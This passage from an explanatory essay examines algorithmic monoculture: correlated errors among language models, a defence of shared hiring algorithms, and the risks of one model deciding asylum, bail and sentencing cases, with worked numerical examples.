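When the firms use their own recruiters, the second recruiter may spot a good candidate whom the first one missed. When they share an algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list. Yet each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of getting the good candidate from 46% to 54% if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 41% to 45% if its rival uses the algorithm. Both therefore switch, and each ends up with a 45% chance instead of 46%. This small loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, which in this example means ranking the candidates correctly more than 75% of the time.

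### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying models from different companies may do less to prevent monoculture than courts or employers hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that the models an office would most want to use may also be the most alike.

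Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reply that such findings depend on what one expects from independent models. Suppose one of the three wrong answers to a question is tempting, and a model that errs picks it 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time. When two such models both err, they pick the same wrong answer 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), without influencing each other or sharing any design. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question and answer, much of the correlation that Kim and colleagues had reported disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

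The result also depends on which models the researchers include. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because a question they all got wrong simply looked hard. The similarity became visible when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got such questions right, so monoculture is hardest to detect when all the models share the same errors.

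This dispute is about why the models make the same mistake. If every model wrongly charges a tenant because the file is misleading, the tenant is no better off than if the models had copied one another. But the cause affects the remedy, since a differently built model might help if the models share a fault from their training, while a court with misleading files needs better evidence.

### The defence of monoculture

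In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against most of these charges. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on hiring. They focus on hiring and first address the fear that a shared algorithm will exclude more people. If a firm rejects an applicant because one other candidate is better, the next firm can't hire that candidate and may well hire the applicant instead. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

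A shared algorithm could exclude different people than separate algorithms would, but Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither system is clearly more exclusionary. Sharing could be more dangerous for a minority, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than all 90 are. But they point out that separate algorithms can also exclude people who aren't at the bottom of any list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second will be unemployed if each firm has a different favourite. If every available algorithm puts some group last, sharing one is worse for that group, but if none does, only separate algorithms can leave a whole group without work.

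Using different algorithms also doesn't ensure that people take turns being rejected. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B unemployed. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they still hire A and C, and B is unemployed again.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about information stronger, because separate algorithms together draw on more evidence than one algorithm of the same quality. They propose combining the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which each algorithm received a candidate's true value plus random noise. The combined algorithm produced the best hires, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. The simulation assumed independent noise, so it favours combining algorithms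 more than real models with correlated errors would. In practice, building the combined system might require collecting every manager's opinion of every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

They also consider a problem that develops over time. If a platform's first few recruiters happen to ignore a good candidate, it may stop showing that candidate to anyone and never discover its mistake. Separate systems are less likely to all overlook the same candidate this way. In their simulations, separate algorithms learned more about the candidates than a single ordinary one did. A combined algorithm learned about as much as the separate ones and made better hires along the way.

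Competition also limits the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, in markets where firms choose their own ranking methods, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach on their own, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

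### Verdicts without a quota

The best part of this defence depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Findings of guilt and grants of asylum have no quota. If a court wrongly refuses one refugee, it doesn't have to accept another instead. A housing office with a fixed budget for waiving late fees would be closer to the hiring case, but most late-fee rules don't set such a budget.

Hedden and Raghavan discuss film awards, where no quota stops every show from honouring the same actor. They accept that a shared ranking would therefore leave out more actors. They expect competition to reduce the problem, because nobody would watch a second show with the same winners. Courts have no similar reason to differ, and people would rightly complain if one court acquitted a defendant to stand out from another. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future work.

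The effect can be large when the number of successful applicants isn't fixed. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, twenty firms each interviewed the applicants whom a randomly chosen language model ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, and random choice is not a good way to hire. When the firms instead had a fixed number of jobs to fill, the newest models produced the best hires even though their errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, so accuracy can matter more than variety.

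Most asylum seekers don't apply to 20 courts, but they may be able to appeal. Suppose 100 people with valid claims and 100 with invalid ones come before a court that decides 20% of each kind wrongly. Every applicant who is refused then appeals, nobody can appeal a grant, and the appeal judge decides each claim afresh with the same error rate.

| How the court decides | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims granted | All errors |
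|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to an independent judge | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Appeal to the same model | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Majority of three independent judges, no appeal | 10 | 10 | 21 |

The last row adds up to 21 because of rounding. An appeal to the same model changes nothing, since it makes the same mistake again. An independent appeal rescues 16 refugees but also admits 16 people without valid claims, so the total number of errors is unchanged. The case for independence here rests on the view that sending a refugee back to danger is worse than admitting someone who doesn't qualify. Many people hold that view about asylum, and a similar one about convicting the innocent, but it is a moral judgment and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

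Combining judges reduces the total number of errors, so Hedden and Raghavan's answer to the objection about information also applies to verdicts with no quota. But this reduction depends heavily on the judges being independent. If the three judges vote as one in 60% of cases, the errors rise from 21 to about 32.

Creel and Hellman's argument applies less well to criminal courts. They say that a single arbitrary rejection by an employer wrongs nobody, but they treat criminal justice as a special case because the stakes are high enough to give courts a duty to be accurate. An innocent person whom one court convicts has already suffered a serious wrong, whatever other courts do. Monoculture makes that wrong worse when the appeal fails because of the same error.

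### Finding a shared mistake

One correction can fix a shared error everywhere, just as it can fix a mistake in a written rule. Hedden and Raghavan think monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes come directly from one algorithm instead of from the interaction of many. If the housing offices discover that their model charges parents who are at a child's bedside, they can change it overnight and search old files for parents who deserve refunds.

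However, someone has to notice the error first, which is harder when one model decides every case. The gap between the Miami asylum judges' grant rates was a sign of error, but a single model that granted 40% of claims everywhere would leave no gap to investigate. The New York bail study also depended on having both lenient and strict judges. If one model always jails a certain kind of defendant, no court will learn whether those defendants would have come back for trial.

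Finding errors quickly also matters more. If ten equally busy offices share a model, an error in it affects ten times as many files each month as it would in one office, so the offices have to find it ten times as fast to keep the number of wrong verdicts the same.

Chinese courts have tried to use software to make human judges more uniform, which raises the same problem in a milder form. In 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar earlier cases in certain situations, including when the law offers no clear rule. In its 2022 opinions on artificial intelligence, the court endorsed software that warns when a ruling deviates from the usual range, but said that such software must not replace judges and that its output is only for reference.

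Suppose five judges would give four, five, six, seven and eight years for the same crime, and the software warns them about any sentence more than a year and a half from the average of six. The most lenient judge moves up to four and a half years and the harshest moves down to seven and a half. If the right sentence is six years, both changes are improvements. If it is four, the mean squared error still falls, from 6 to 5.3, because the harshest judge has moved closer to it. But the only judge who was right is now wrong, and later judges will find no four-year sentences in the court's records. The average is still six years, so the software will keep warning judges who choose four.

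A court could keep that evidence by recording the sentence each judge had in mind before seeing the warning. The housing offices could similarly send a random sample of files to officers who haven't seen the model's verdict. They could use those second opinions only to decide which kinds of file to re-examine, then apply any correction to every tenant affected. This could preserve a source of disagreement without treating similar tenants differently.

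The officers might still miss the same errors as the model. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT appeared closely resembled those of the language models across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few to prove much, but the resemblance would not be surprising, since the models learned from human writing. The offices would benefit from some reviewers who know the tenants' circumstances at first hand, such as a hospital social worker, who may recognise a good excuse that both the model and the officers have learned to ignore.
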